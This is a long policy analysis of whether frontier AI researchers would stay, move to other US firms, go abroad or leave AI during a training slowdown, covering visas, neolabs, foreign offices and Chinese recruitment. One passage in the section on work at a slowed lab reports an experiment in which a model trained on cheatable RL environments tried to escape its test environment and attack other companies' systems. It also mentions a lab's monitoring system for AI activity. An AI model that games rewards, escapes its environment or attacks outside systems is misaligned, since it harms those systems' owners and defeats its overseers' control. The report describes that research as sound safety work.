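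China's K visa, introduced on 1 October 2025, covers exchanges, research, entrepreneurship and business, but the official description doesn't make clear whether holders may take an ordinary job. Many newspapers presented it as a rival to the H-1B because it came less than two weeks after the H-1B fee took effect. Chinese citizens don't need it, and China doesn't recognise dual nationality, so among the US labs' Chinese-born researchers it would mainly help those who have become American citizens.

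Canada has appealed most directly to H-1B holders. It promised them an accelerated immigration route in its November 2025 budget, two years after its first permit for them closed.

Most of these programmes would accept a frontier researcher easily. The researcher in the pay example earns $500,000 before equity. Singapore's pay threshold is about $280,000 a year, Hong Kong's about $320,000 and Japan's about $130,000, while Germany's Blue Card requires only about €50,000. Someone with well-cited papers would also have a good chance of a British endorsement. Ordinary software engineers have a much narrower choice, because few earn enough for Singapore's pass or have the record Britain looks for.

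### Do the programmes cause moves?

A large number of applications doesn't prove that a visa programme has moved anyone. Canada's 2023 permit reached its limit of 10,000 applications within two days, but applicants could keep their American jobs and hold the permit as a backup. In 2025, the Hong Kong government reported that only a little over half of the Top Talent Pass holders whose first visas had expired had applied to renew them.

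Studies with a comparison group give better evidence that visas can change where people go. *The Effect of Immigration Policy on Founding Location Choice* (Lee and Glennon, 2023) found that Canada's visa for startup founders made immigrants living in the United States 69% more likely to have a startup in Canada, though very few of them had one. *Third-Country Effects of U.S. Immigration Policy* (Brinatti and Guo, 2023) compared groups of immigrants more and less exposed to a 2017 tightening of H-1B rules, and found that the tightening increased skilled immigration to Canada.

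Neither study is about frontier researchers. Founders may care more than employees about a visa that lets them start a company. Many of the people who chose Canada after 2017 had never worked in the United States and had to choose a country anyway, whereas a researcher in San Francisco would have to give up a job and a home to move.

The 100 Chinese-origin researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed are more like the frontier researchers this report is about. Only three of them moved to a country other than China between 2019 and 2025. During those years, Britain opened its Global Talent visa and Hong Kong and Singapore opened their passes, while Canada already offered work permits processed in two weeks. Most of the hundred could probably have used at least one of these. Most of the ten who went to China wouldn't have needed a visa, unless they had changed nationality. The sample is small,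 but it suggests that easy visas alone draw very few established researchers away while US labs are growing.

In a slowdown, the foreign visa programmes would probably matter most to researchers who had already decided to leave, by affecting which country they chose and how soon they could start. A researcher with offers in London and Amsterdam might choose London because the British visa doesn't depend on the employer, which makes it safer to join a startup that could fail.

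### Who would have no choice

Visa rules wouldn't stop US citizens or green-card holders from staying in the US through a slowdown, or Chinese citizens from going home. A senior researcher on a temporary visa with a strong record could probably find another American sponsor within 60 days, or move to almost any country in the table.

Visa rules would constrain junior staff most, especially those born in India. Someone two years out of a master's degree may still be working on a student visa, without an H-1B. They have few publications and little chance of an O-1, and those born in India face a wait of more than a decade for an EB-2 green card. If their lab dismissed them during an industry-wide halt, they might have to leave the US even if they were willing to take a lower-paid job in California.

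A partner's right to work could decide whether some researchers leave. The husband or wife of an H-1B holder generally can't work in the US until the holder has an approved green-card petition or has spent more than six years on the visa, while Britain, the Netherlands and Singapore let most partners work from the start. A couple might accept living on one salary in San Francisco while the job offers frontier research and valuable shares. If the lab stopped training models and its share price fell, they might move for the partner's career.

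The rules also affect people who haven't arrived yet. A new PhD in Zurich or Bangalore who wanted to join an American startup would have to find one willing to risk the $100,000 fee, and the leading labs might have stopped hiring. Many such graduates would probably take jobs outside the United States, and counts of departures from the country would not include them.

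## Would most stay, join another US company, or leave AI?

Researchers already at a leading lab would usually have an easier time than new graduates looking for a first job, because the lab would probably want to keep them. Whether they stayed would depend partly on what work the lab could give them.

### Work at a slowed lab

Safety research can use many of the same skills as the work it replaces. In 2026 Anthropic trained a large model on 80 reinforcement learning (RL) environments that let it cheat, to see how cheating changed its behaviour. Anthropic reported in August that, in simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. An RL researcher could run that experiment without learning a new field.

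During its summer pause, OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work in the move to more secure systems. It also built a monitoring system that, according to OpenAI, uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Reducing that overhead is a hard engineering problem that would occupy some people for a while.

Research on training efficiency would probably suit displaced pretraining researchers best, because it's close to their old work. But it would also weaken the slowdown, since each improvement would let the lab build a more capable model on the same chips once training restarted. A lab that took the slowdown seriously might have to limit this work, which could lead some researchers to leave.

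Product work has a mixed record as a substitute for research. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that some researchers resented DeepMind's shift from open-ended science to improving and selling Gemini, its main model. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 "were asked to build products for Google". But staff also attributed departures to low morale, rivals' pay and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public, so the change of work is only part of the explanation.

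In the year to July 2026, DeepMind also reassigned most of the scientists behind AlphaFold2, its system for predicting protein shapes. The AlphaFold2 paper had 29 authors, and 13 have left DeepMind since it came out in 2021. That is about 11% a year, which isn't unusual for an AI lab. Three of the 13, including the Nobel laureate John Jumper, went to Anthropic in summer 2026, so reassignment may have led a few people to leave.

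A researcher whose lab refuses them computing power is in a similar position to one in a long slowdown. The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI staff must ask senior leaders for computing credits, and that teams outside the main language-model work often got too little to test their ideas. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left in January 2026 after the company reportedly turned down his repeated requests for more computing power. He said he wanted to explore research that was "hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*.

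OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, and its science division that spring. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, and Kevin Weil, who led the science division, both resigned, while other research teams absorbed the science division (The Indian Express, *OpenAI sees executive departures amid enterprise pivot, pullback from ‘side quests’*, 2026). A lab that slowed down might likewise lose the leaders of the projects it stopped, while most of their staff accepted new assignments. But Tworek could look for more compute at a rival, and he would have had less reason to leave if every leading lab had slowed down.

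### Departures during the 2026 pauses

Several senior people left OpenAI around the time of its summer pause, but no public account attributes any of their departures to the pause. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist, announced in July that he was leaving after almost nine years. He had been considering it for some time and thought he could work on AI safety outside a frontier lab, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va* (2026). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left during a reorganisation. Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer, left in August to start a company and said publicly that he had confidence in OpenAI, according to Infobae's *Cómo el temor a una IA fuera de control* (2026).

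Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause. He gave no figures, but the best-known resignation of the following weeks fits his claim. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic on 8 September, when most of its RL training had already resumed. He objected to the race between developers and wanted more coordination between companies and governments.

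The pauses were so short that a rise in resignations would have been hard to see. About a third of the people OpenAI hired between 2021 and early 2023 had left two years later, according to figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. That is about 18% a year, so a group of 1,000 would lose around eight people in two weeks. If a two-week pause had doubled that rate, outsiders could easily have missed the eight extra departures. Most people also need more than two weeks to find a job, and training had restarted by then.

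### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is the best evidence of what lab staff think about slowing down. It had 1,134 signatures when it launched on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and 1,224 by the next day. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they are asking to prepare for a slowdown, not calling for one now.

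People signed for different reasons. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. Achiam also signed, though he worries about sprawling regulation.

Employees also risked little by signing. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and that both companies told CNN they supported the aim. Some employees may have felt they ought to agree with the boss in public.

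The signatories are a minority of technical staff. Zeki Data, the British company behind Nolan's figures, tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten AI companies. Even if all the signatories were in that group, they would make up only 6% of it. Their share of frontier researchers could be much higher, because many research leaders signed. Nobody knows how many of the others disagreed with the letter, never saw it or don't sign letters.

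Most people who want a coordinated slowdown probably wouldn't work around one that covered all the leading developers. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and a binding agreement would deal with that problem. Someone who shares Gao's view would have little reason to move to Abu Dhabi and restart the race there. If only one lab stopped, though, the race would continue, and a signatory could sincerely decide to join whichever rival seemed most careful.

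People who worry about safety have also founded frontier labs. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over how to develop AI safely, then built one of its main competitors. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence to build superintelligence that is safe. People like them might support a slowdown and still think their own project should be exempt.

The letter also provides the least information about the people who matter most to the relocation objection, those who would want to carry on whatever the rules were, because they probably didn't sign it.

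### Startups in the same city

Many researchers who leave the big labs found or join smaller companies, often called neolabs. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 neolabs that started within two years and together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

The table covers some of the best-known American ones. The newest figures come from Singh, Rojas's *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (2026), and UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google’s former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion*. The staff numbers for the first four companies and the funding figures for Reflection AI and Periodic Labs date from 2025 and are probably too low now.

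| Company | Founders and where they had worked | Money raised | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI) and others | $8bn | About 20 |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati (OpenAI) and others | $2bn | About 30 at launch |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou (Google DeepMind) | $2bn in one round | About 60 |
| Periodic Labs | Liam Fedus (OpenAI) and Ekin Dogus Cubuk (Google DeepMind) | $300m | More than 20 |
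| Mirendil | Behnam Neyshabur (Google DeepMind) and Harsh Mehta | $1.2bn | – |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean and three colleagues (Google) | $1.2bn | 43 |

Few of these companies publish how much compute they have, though we can roughly estimate from their funding what they could afford. In 2025 Safe Superintelligence mainly used Google's own AI chips. A training run at the 10²⁵-operation limit in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would take about seven million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their top speed. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would cost about $18 million, less than 2% of what Discovery Loop has raised.

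So the ban's limit would constrain these startups, but rules based on a company's revenue would let researchers continue fairly advanced work at most of them.

The neolabs couldn't quickly replace the leading labs, however. All 29 together raised $23 billion, less than 3% of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend, mostly on compute. A long slowdown might narrow the gap, because cloud companies could have more chips to rent if the big labs trained less, and the startups would have more time to catch up.

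At the moment, the big labs often win people back. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines who had worked at OpenAI, left the startup in July 2026. She said that being a co-founder was hurting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, she was reported to be rejoining OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve their successors, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). She was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, and two of the others, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, had returned to OpenAI.

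Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI, returned in 2024, and joined OpenAI in June 2026. A slowdown would make researchers less likely to return to the big labs, because those labs would no longer offer the frontier work that draws people back.

### Who leaves each lab, and where they go

SignalFire's May 2025 figures are still the usual source on retention. Two years after being hired, 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic's rate could easily be different now, because these people joined by early 2023, before its shares became so valuable.

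According to Nolan, Zeki's newer data show that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left. The ratio was 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 3 to 1 at Meta. DeepMind's fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026.

These ratios depend heavily on how fast a lab hires, not just on how loyal its staff are. Anthropic's technical workforce has grown by 152% a year since 2022. If it grew at roughly that rate in 2025, a ratio of 22 hires per departure means it lost about seven people for every 100 it had at the start of the year. For OpenAI, which grew by 97% a year, the same calculation gives about 21 per 100. If a lab froze hiring during a slowdown, its ratio would fall sharply even if resignations didn't rise.

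Most of the people who leave DeepMind join its competitors. In the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Some may have joined those companies' offices in London, where DeepMind has its headquarters, so the figures don't show how many moved to another country.

In an industry-wide slowdown, these three labs might stop hiring frontier researchers. Suppose the five leading US labs employ 1,500 of them, 15% leave in a normal year, and 60% of those go to a rival, as at DeepMind. Then about 135 people a year who would normally move to a rival could not. Some would stay, and the rest would have to look at startups, other industries or foreign employers. The true number could be several times higher, because 1,500 is a low estimate.

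For most of those who did leave, an American startup would be by far the easiest choice. Even someone on an H-1B could usually move without another lottery or the $100,000 fee. Researchers could keep their children at the same school, and their partners could keep their jobs. Researchers would lose their unvested shares, as they would by moving abroad, but a startup could offer them a large stake instead.

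Researchers already change companies far more often than countries. OpenAI's recruits left at about 18% a year in SignalFire's data, while the Chinese-origin researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed left the United States at about 2.3% a year. The two groups are different, but the gap is so wide that a limit on only the largest developers would probably send many more people to other US companies than abroad.

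The neolabs might not have room for everyone. If all 29 were the size of Discovery Loop, they would have about 1,200 jobs in total, most already filled, and some of the companies are outside the United States. Investors have been willing to fund more jobs. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes a company that raised $1 billion without a product. But investors might not remain willing during a slowdown, particularly if they expected the government to lower the threshold once startups began to catch up.

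### Leaving AI

Few frontier researchers are known to have left AI completely, and there is no count of them. Coxon left the industry altogether at 27, after three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and said he might study poetry.

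A real slowdown would probably prevent some resignations like Coxon's, because it would address his main complaint. It might also lead some people to quit if they had tolerated the hours and the public criticism because they found the work exciting.

These cases probably overstate how many researchers leave for reasons of conscience and understate how many leave quietly for other work. Newspapers report on a researcher who resigns with a warning about human extinction, but usually not on one who joins a hedge fund or takes a year off. Heads of safety and ethics also get more coverage than the engineers below them.

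More people seem to leave frontier research but keep working with AI. Miles Wang, for example, left OpenAI for a drug-discovery startup in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*). Periodic Labs works on AI for physics and chemistry. A limit on general-purpose frontier models might leave much of this work unaffected, which would make it attractive in a slowdown.

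People could also move to ordinary technology companies. The Pragmatic Engineer lists Stripe, Databricks and Microsoft among the companies that both OpenAI and Anthropic recruit from most, and former employees of those companies could presumably return.

Universities offer more freedom than AI companies but much less pay and compute. Some researchers already work at both. Dawn Song is a professor at Berkeley and a vice-president at Meta, and Boaz Barak works at Harvard and OpenAI. They could return to full-time academic work without moving.

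Governments have hired a few frontier researchers to test models. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for its British counterpart. A slowdown would create more of these jobs if officials had to decide when training could restart, but they pay far less than labs do.

Share wealth lets some people stop working. Each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell about $250 million of stock in the listing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Most people hired recently have far less. After two years, the researcher in the pay example would have received $4 million of shares, or about $2 million after tax. Spending 4% of that a year would provide $80,000, just enough to pay the rent in San Francisco. Someone who had joined early and had $20 million left after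 tax could spend $800,000 a year at the same rate.

People who are rich enough to retire don't always do so. Jeff Dean surely didn't need another job when he left Google in August 2026 after 27 years, but he became chief executive of Discovery Loop.

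## Could the US labs' own offices abroad become the way out?

Some researchers could leave the United States without changing employers, because the leading US labs already have offices abroad. A lab could use one to keep a researcher who has to leave the country, or to continue work it has stopped at home. A researcher could also transfer abroad in order to join a local employer later.

### Where the offices are

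A big foreign office isn't necessarily a research base. Google's Irish subsidiary had 5,331 staff in 2025, 3,363 of them in sales and marketing, according to The Irish Times' *Google Ireland revenue rises on higher search use* (2026).

OpenAI announced in February 2026 that London would become its largest research hub outside San Francisco. Its team there had about 30 researchers and was contributing to the coding assistant Codex and to GPT-5.2, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). The company says its London staff will "own key components" of its frontier research, according to ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’*. Researchers are probably a minority even in London, since RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* reports around 200 people there across research, engineering, customer support, policy and sales.

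Anthropic had more than 200 employees in London in April 2026, including about 60 AI safety researchers (Mobile World Live, *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion*, 2026). It describes its Zurich office as research-focused. Its newer offices seem to mainly serve business customers. When it announced its Paris and Munich offices, Anthropic (2025) said its staff in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had tripled in a year.

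The table includes Microsoft because it has used foreign offices to get around US visa limits for nearly two decades. A dash means there is no reliable public figure.

| Company | City | Latest headcount | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | London | About 200 | Mixed, with some frontier research |
| OpenAI | Dublin | – | European headquarters |
| OpenAI | Paris, Munich, Tokyo, Seoul | – | Mainly sales and customer support |
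| Anthropic | London | Over 200 | Mixed, with about 60 safety researchers |
| Anthropic | Zurich | – | Research |
| Anthropic | Dublin | – | Mainly sales, engineering and operations |
| Anthropic | Paris, Munich, Tokyo, Seoul, Bengaluru | – | Mainly sales and customer support |
| Google DeepMind | London | About 2,000 in all of Britain | Frontier research; headquarters |
| Google DeepMind | Zurich, Paris, and cities in Canada and Germany | – | Research |
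| Google DeepMind | Singapore, Bengaluru, Tokyo | – | Research and applied engineering |
| Meta | Paris | – | Research, including early work on its Llama models |
| Meta | London | – | Mixed |
| Microsoft | London | – | Research on language models |
| Microsoft | Beijing, Shanghai | Most of a group of about 7,000 engineers | Research and applied engineering |
| Microsoft | Vancouver | – | Applied engineering, with some research |

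### Google DeepMind in London

Google DeepMind has far more AI staff abroad than OpenAI or Anthropic. It employs about 2,000 people in Britain, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. That is about a third of the roughly 6,000 employees worldwide that Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind* gives for 2025. The British company's accounts can't confirm this, because other Alphabet companies employ the staff and charge DeepMind for them. Those charges came to £1.01 billion in 2024, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

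Google has owned DeepMind since 2014 and pays for everything it does. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* attributes all of the British company's £1.3 billion in 2024 revenue to research and development for other Alphabet companies. Google also promised in writing to support it financially for at least another year.

The British company doesn't seem to have much compute of its own either. It used 7.4 gigawatt-hours of electricity and heating in 2024, an average of about 0.85 megawatts. If all of that had gone to Nvidia H100 chips, it would have powered about 600, which would have taken about 16 months to complete a training run at the limit in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The chips that train Gemini are presumably in data centres belonging to other Google companies. They may not all be in the United States, since Google has large data centres in Ireland, Belgium,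 the Netherlands and Finland.

If Alphabet agreed to a pause, Google DeepMind's managers in London could not start a large training run without its approval. Alphabet sets the budget for chips. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that most of its planned capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026 would go to Google DeepMind and cloud computing, as Banker.bg's *Google планира да удвои разходите си за технологии за изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports. In August 2026, Demis Hassabis, who had run Google DeepMind from London, stepped down as chief executive to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then its chief technology officer, took over as its head with the rank of senior vice-president, according to 24tv.ua's *Google змінює керівництво DeepMind на тлі нової хвилі боротьби за штучний інтелект*. Kavukcuoglu had reportedly moved to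 California the year before.

### Keeping people who can't stay in the US

If a researcher's US visa was about to end, a lab could move them to its office in London or Zurich, where they could keep the same employer and, if the lab agreed, the same unvested shares.

Their pay might not fall much. OpenAI's British company spent an average of £2.3 million (about $3 million) on each of its 110 employees in 2025, about two-thirds of it in shares, according to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026). That is more than the $2.3 million a London employer would need to spend to match the San Francisco package in the pay example. The average covers all staff, and a few very highly paid researchers may have raised it.

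Microsoft has long used Vancouver in this way. The city is about three hours from Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, and the company opened a development centre there in 2007, partly for people who couldn't get US visas. In 2023 it added a research lab with ties to its lab in Beijing. Staff who work abroad for a year can also apply to enter the United States on an L-1 visa, which is for transfers within a company and has no annual cap.

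Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, tested whether other companies responded to visa limits by hiring abroad. In 2004 the annual cap on new H-1B visas for companies fell from 195,000 to 65,000. Glennon linked visa applications to government surveys of 2,263 US multinationals. She compared firms that had applied for many H-1Bs in 2001, relative to their US workforce, with firms that had applied for none. Employment abroad had followed similar trends in the two groups before the cap fell. Afterwards, the heavy applicants increased their employment abroad by 27% more. They also became 10% more likely to start research and development in a new country.

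Companies that rely on H-1Bs might have expanded abroad in those years for some other reason, so Glennon also studied the H-1B lotteries of 2007 and 2008. A computer chose the petitions at random, so some firms lost more of theirs than others by chance. For every H-1B job that went unfilled, firms created about 0.42 jobs abroad. Among firms already operating in at least 15 countries, the figure was 0.93. An earlier version of the study put the overall figure at 0.3, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020).

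So an average multinational that wanted ten H-1B workers but got only five visas would hire about two people abroad and leave the other three jobs unfilled. One of the most international firms would hire four or five abroad.

Much of the extra hiring was in China and India, where companies could hire local engineers, and in Canada, where Glennon thinks they often hired the same immigrants they had wanted to bring to the United States. At companies' existing offices, all of the growth was in research and development jobs.

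The average multinational in the study operated in only about two countries. Google, Meta and Microsoft much more closely resemble the firms in the most international group, and Anthropic, with offices in at least eight foreign countries, is somewhere in between. These companies could probably keep many of the researchers who lost their visas. Glennon told Osmonbekov (2026), in *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H-1B visas*, that startups have fewer options. A neolab with 40 people in San Francisco may have no foreign office.

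The companies Glennon studied wanted to grow and couldn't get enough visas. A lab that had halted training might not want to pay for transfers. The study also measures extra jobs abroad rather than moves by people who already worked in California.

If the labs wanted to move people, their offices abroad could grow quickly. The average headcount of OpenAI's British company doubled from 55 to 110 in 2025, and its London office had about 200 people by April 2026. OpenAI's new London office will have room for 544 people from 2027, and Anthropic's for about 800. Together, the new offices could hold about 940 more people than the two companies had in London in April, which is more than half of 1,500, the lowest estimate of the number of frontier researchers at the five labs. Many of those desks are presumably for sales and support staff, but a lab that needed to move researchers quickly could give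 them those desks. A British Global Talent visa takes up to about 11 weeks, so a lab could probably move dozens of people within a few months.

### Continuing work that has stopped at home

If a company paused all its frontier training, its foreign offices would have to stop too. London staff need the same code, computing clusters and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as their colleagues in California, and headquarters controls access to all of them.

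Headquarters also controls the money. OpenAI's British company does research for its US parent, which reimburses the costs and adds a profit margin. If the parent stopped paying for frontier research, the British company would have no obvious way to fund it. OpenAI also paused its main British data-centre project in April 2026, so its London staff have no large local cluster. Without access to the parent's systems, they could analyse old results or run small experiments on rented chips, but they couldn't train a frontier model.

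A law that covered only work done on US soil would be different, because the lab's managers might want the work to continue abroad. If Congress banned large training runs in the United States but didn't mention foreign subsidiaries, a lab could try to train its next model in Europe. It would need enough chips there, permission to send its code and weights abroad, and a team to run the training on site, since anyone directing it from San Francisco might be breaking the law.

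Google could most easily continue frontier work abroad, because it has DeepMind's staff in Britain and its own data centres in Europe. The 30 researchers OpenAI had in London in February would struggle to replace the pretraining and RL teams at headquarters. OpenAI would have to move many more people and rent a large cluster abroad. Anthropic would also have to move people, because many of its London team have never run a large training project, though its safety researchers could help.

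The US government could make such a move difficult even if the original law didn't cover it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The Trump administration dropped it that May, just before most companies had to comply. A similar rule could force a lab to choose between leaving its best models behind and training new ones from scratch. The labs also have most of their customers, investors and staff in the United States, so openly avoiding a new safety law would be a big political risk.

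### Moving on to a local employer

A researcher who transfers to London can get to know local founders and investors while still working for a US lab. Anthropic's new office is in the city's Knowledge Quarter, which also has Google DeepMind, Meta and the British AI companies Synthesia and Wayve, according to CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026). A researcher there might be able to change employers without leaving the neighbourhood, although a British non-compete clause could delay the move.

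David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London in autumn 2025. He has since raised $1.1 billion and built a team that includes three other former DeepMind researchers, according to CzechCrunch's *Nový evropský AI rekord*. Two American venture capital firms led the investment, and a British government fund took part. If DeepMind had moved all its research to California after Google bought it, some of these people might well have started the company there.

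A foreign office can also lose people to another US lab. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai left Google DeepMind in late 2024 to open OpenAI's Zurich office, and by the following summer Meta had hired all three. A slowdown at all the leading US labs would probably prevent such moves.

Microsoft Research Asia, which opened in Beijing in 1998, has the longest record of people moving from a US company's lab to local employers. Its first two directors, Kai-Fu Lee and Ya-Qin Zhang, had been working in the United States. Lee later ran Google's Chinese business and founded the AI company 01.AI, while Zhang became president of Baidu. Other alumni include Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Tang Xiaoou, who co-founded the computer-vision company SenseTime. Another, Jiang Daxin, founded StepFun, one of China's main AI startups, in 2023.

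All four researchers who developed ResNet, a 2015 design for training much deeper neural networks, worked at the Beijing lab. Three of them (Zhang Xiangyu, Ren Shaoqing and Sun Jian) went on to Chinese companies. The fourth, Kaiming He, moved to Facebook's research lab in California and later became a professor at MIT.

These cases can't be used to estimate how often researchers left, because people remember the alumni who founded large companies and forget those who stayed at Microsoft. Most of the lab's researchers had started their careers in China, so the lab probably did more to train people there than to draw researchers out of the United States. But it seems to have given Chinese companies many of their senior researchers over two decades.

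In 2024 Microsoft tried to move some of its China-based AI staff in the other direction. It asked about 700 to 800 people, mostly Chinese engineers in machine learning and cloud computing, to consider transferring to the United States, Ireland, Australia or New Zealand, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in ChannelNews' *Microsoft Asks Some Staff In China To Relocate*. *Relocation of Microsoft's Chinese AI Team Won't Impact Related Operations in China* (Lu, 2024) put the number who had received emails at only about 100. The figures may differ because Microsoft hadn't yet contacted everyone it planned to ask.

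Microsoft said the transfers were optional, and Lu's source said most of the affected staff could take other jobs at the company. Microsoft hasn't published how many accepted a transfer. *Microsoft asks China-based AI workers to move overseas amid rising US-China tensions* (Feng and Pan) also reported that the company had stopped hiring in China, citing one person familiar with the matter.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no offices in China. A researcher who accepted a transfer abroad within either company would therefore be closer to startups in London or Zurich than to DeepSeek or Moonshot.

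## Would Chinese-born researchers go to Chinese labs?

Researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic who wanted to work in China would have to resign and join a Chinese company or start one. The table lists five of the best-known people who have gone to China from US labs or universities. Post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining, including RL. Multimodal models handle images, video and sound as well as text.

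| Researcher | Role before | Role in China | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Yonghui | Vice-president of research, Google DeepMind | Head of foundational research at Seed, ByteDance's AI unit | 2025 |
| Vinces Yao Shunyu | Researcher, OpenAI | Chief AI scientist at Tencent and head of its foundation models | 2025 |
| Zhou Hao | Researcher on the Gemini models, Google DeepMind | Head of post-training research for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models | 2026 |
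| Tian Yonglong | Researcher, OpenAI | Head of multimodal models for Hunyuan, Tencent's family of models | 2026 |
| Yang Zhilin | Doctoral student, Carnegie Mellon | Founder of Moonshot AI | Returned in 2019, founded Moonshot in 2023 |

Yang went home soon after his doctorate, so he turned down American jobs but didn't leave one. The other four left Google or OpenAI while both companies were growing fast, so some people will go even without a slowdown, but four people are too few to show how common this is.

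Another researcher called Yao Shunyu, a former physicist, left Anthropic in 2025. In *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025), he attributed about 40% of his decision to Anthropic's statements about China, which it had called an "adversarial nation". He said the other reasons mostly involved internal information he couldn't share. He still moved to another US lab, Google DeepMind, but he wouldn't have had that choice if all the leading labs had stopped training.

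### Command of a team

Besides money, Chinese companies have offered senior returnees control over research. ByteDance had Wu report directly to its chief executive, Liang Rubo, according to Segye Ilbo. Wu had spent 17 years at Google, where he was a senior figure. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* describes how he helped reorganise the research teams at Seed and divide resources between current models and longer-term work.

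Vinces Yao's promotion was a much bigger step up. He had joined OpenAI in 2024 and worked on Operator, which controls a computer for the user, and on Deep Research, which searches for information and writes reports. In December 2025, when he was 28, Tencent made him its chief AI scientist, reporting to the company's president. It also put him in charge of two new departments, for language models and AI infrastructure, according to Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026). In July 2026 Tencent added its multimodal models to his department. wallstreet-online's *China lockt KI-Eliten aus dem Silicon Valley* quotes him saying his personal goal is to build a long-term organisation in China for developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities).

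It's hard to know how much authority drew Yao to Tencent and how much pay did. Chinese media speculated that his package was more than 100 million yuan (about $14 million), but Tencent called the figure a rumour, according to The Decoder's *Tencent poaches AI researcher from OpenAI*.

Several less famous returnees also told Mint that being Chinese made it harder to reach leadership roles in the United States. Jeff Li, a computer scientist on an H-1B visa at Microsoft, wanted to try product management but thought that US companies tended to hire Chinese people as engineers. He moved to a Chinese technology company in 2021. Offering Chinese researchers more shares to stay at a US lab wouldn't address this complaint.

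For some academics, the main offer is an institute. Zhu Song-Chun returned to China in 2020, after 28 years in the United States, when Beijing's city government invited him to set up an institute for general AI. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) cites a Guardian report that he told a friend China had given him resources he could never have got in America.

Hardware and supply chains may give robotics researchers a practical reason to go. Jiang Xu, who worked on GPT-4 at OpenAI, founded a robotics startup in Shenzhen in 2024 and has called both a particular Chinese strength. Shenzhen has more than 100 companies making humanoid robots, so a team can buy a part, test it and replace it quickly. A researcher whose language-model project had stopped might well choose robotics, which many limits on frontier training wouldn't cover.

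### How Chinese companies recruit

When Meta said in April 2026 that it would lay off 10% of its staff, the headhunter Allen Sun quickly booked a trip to Menlo Park, where Meta is based. Layoffs during a slowdown would give recruiters like him many more people to approach. They didn't get that opportunity during the 2026 pauses, because the labs gave their staff other work.

Companies also recruit at conferences. ByteDance and Kuaishou, which runs a video app, had booths at NeurIPS in San Diego in 2025. A booth is probably most useful for finding doctoral students, since a company that wants a particular senior researcher can write to them.

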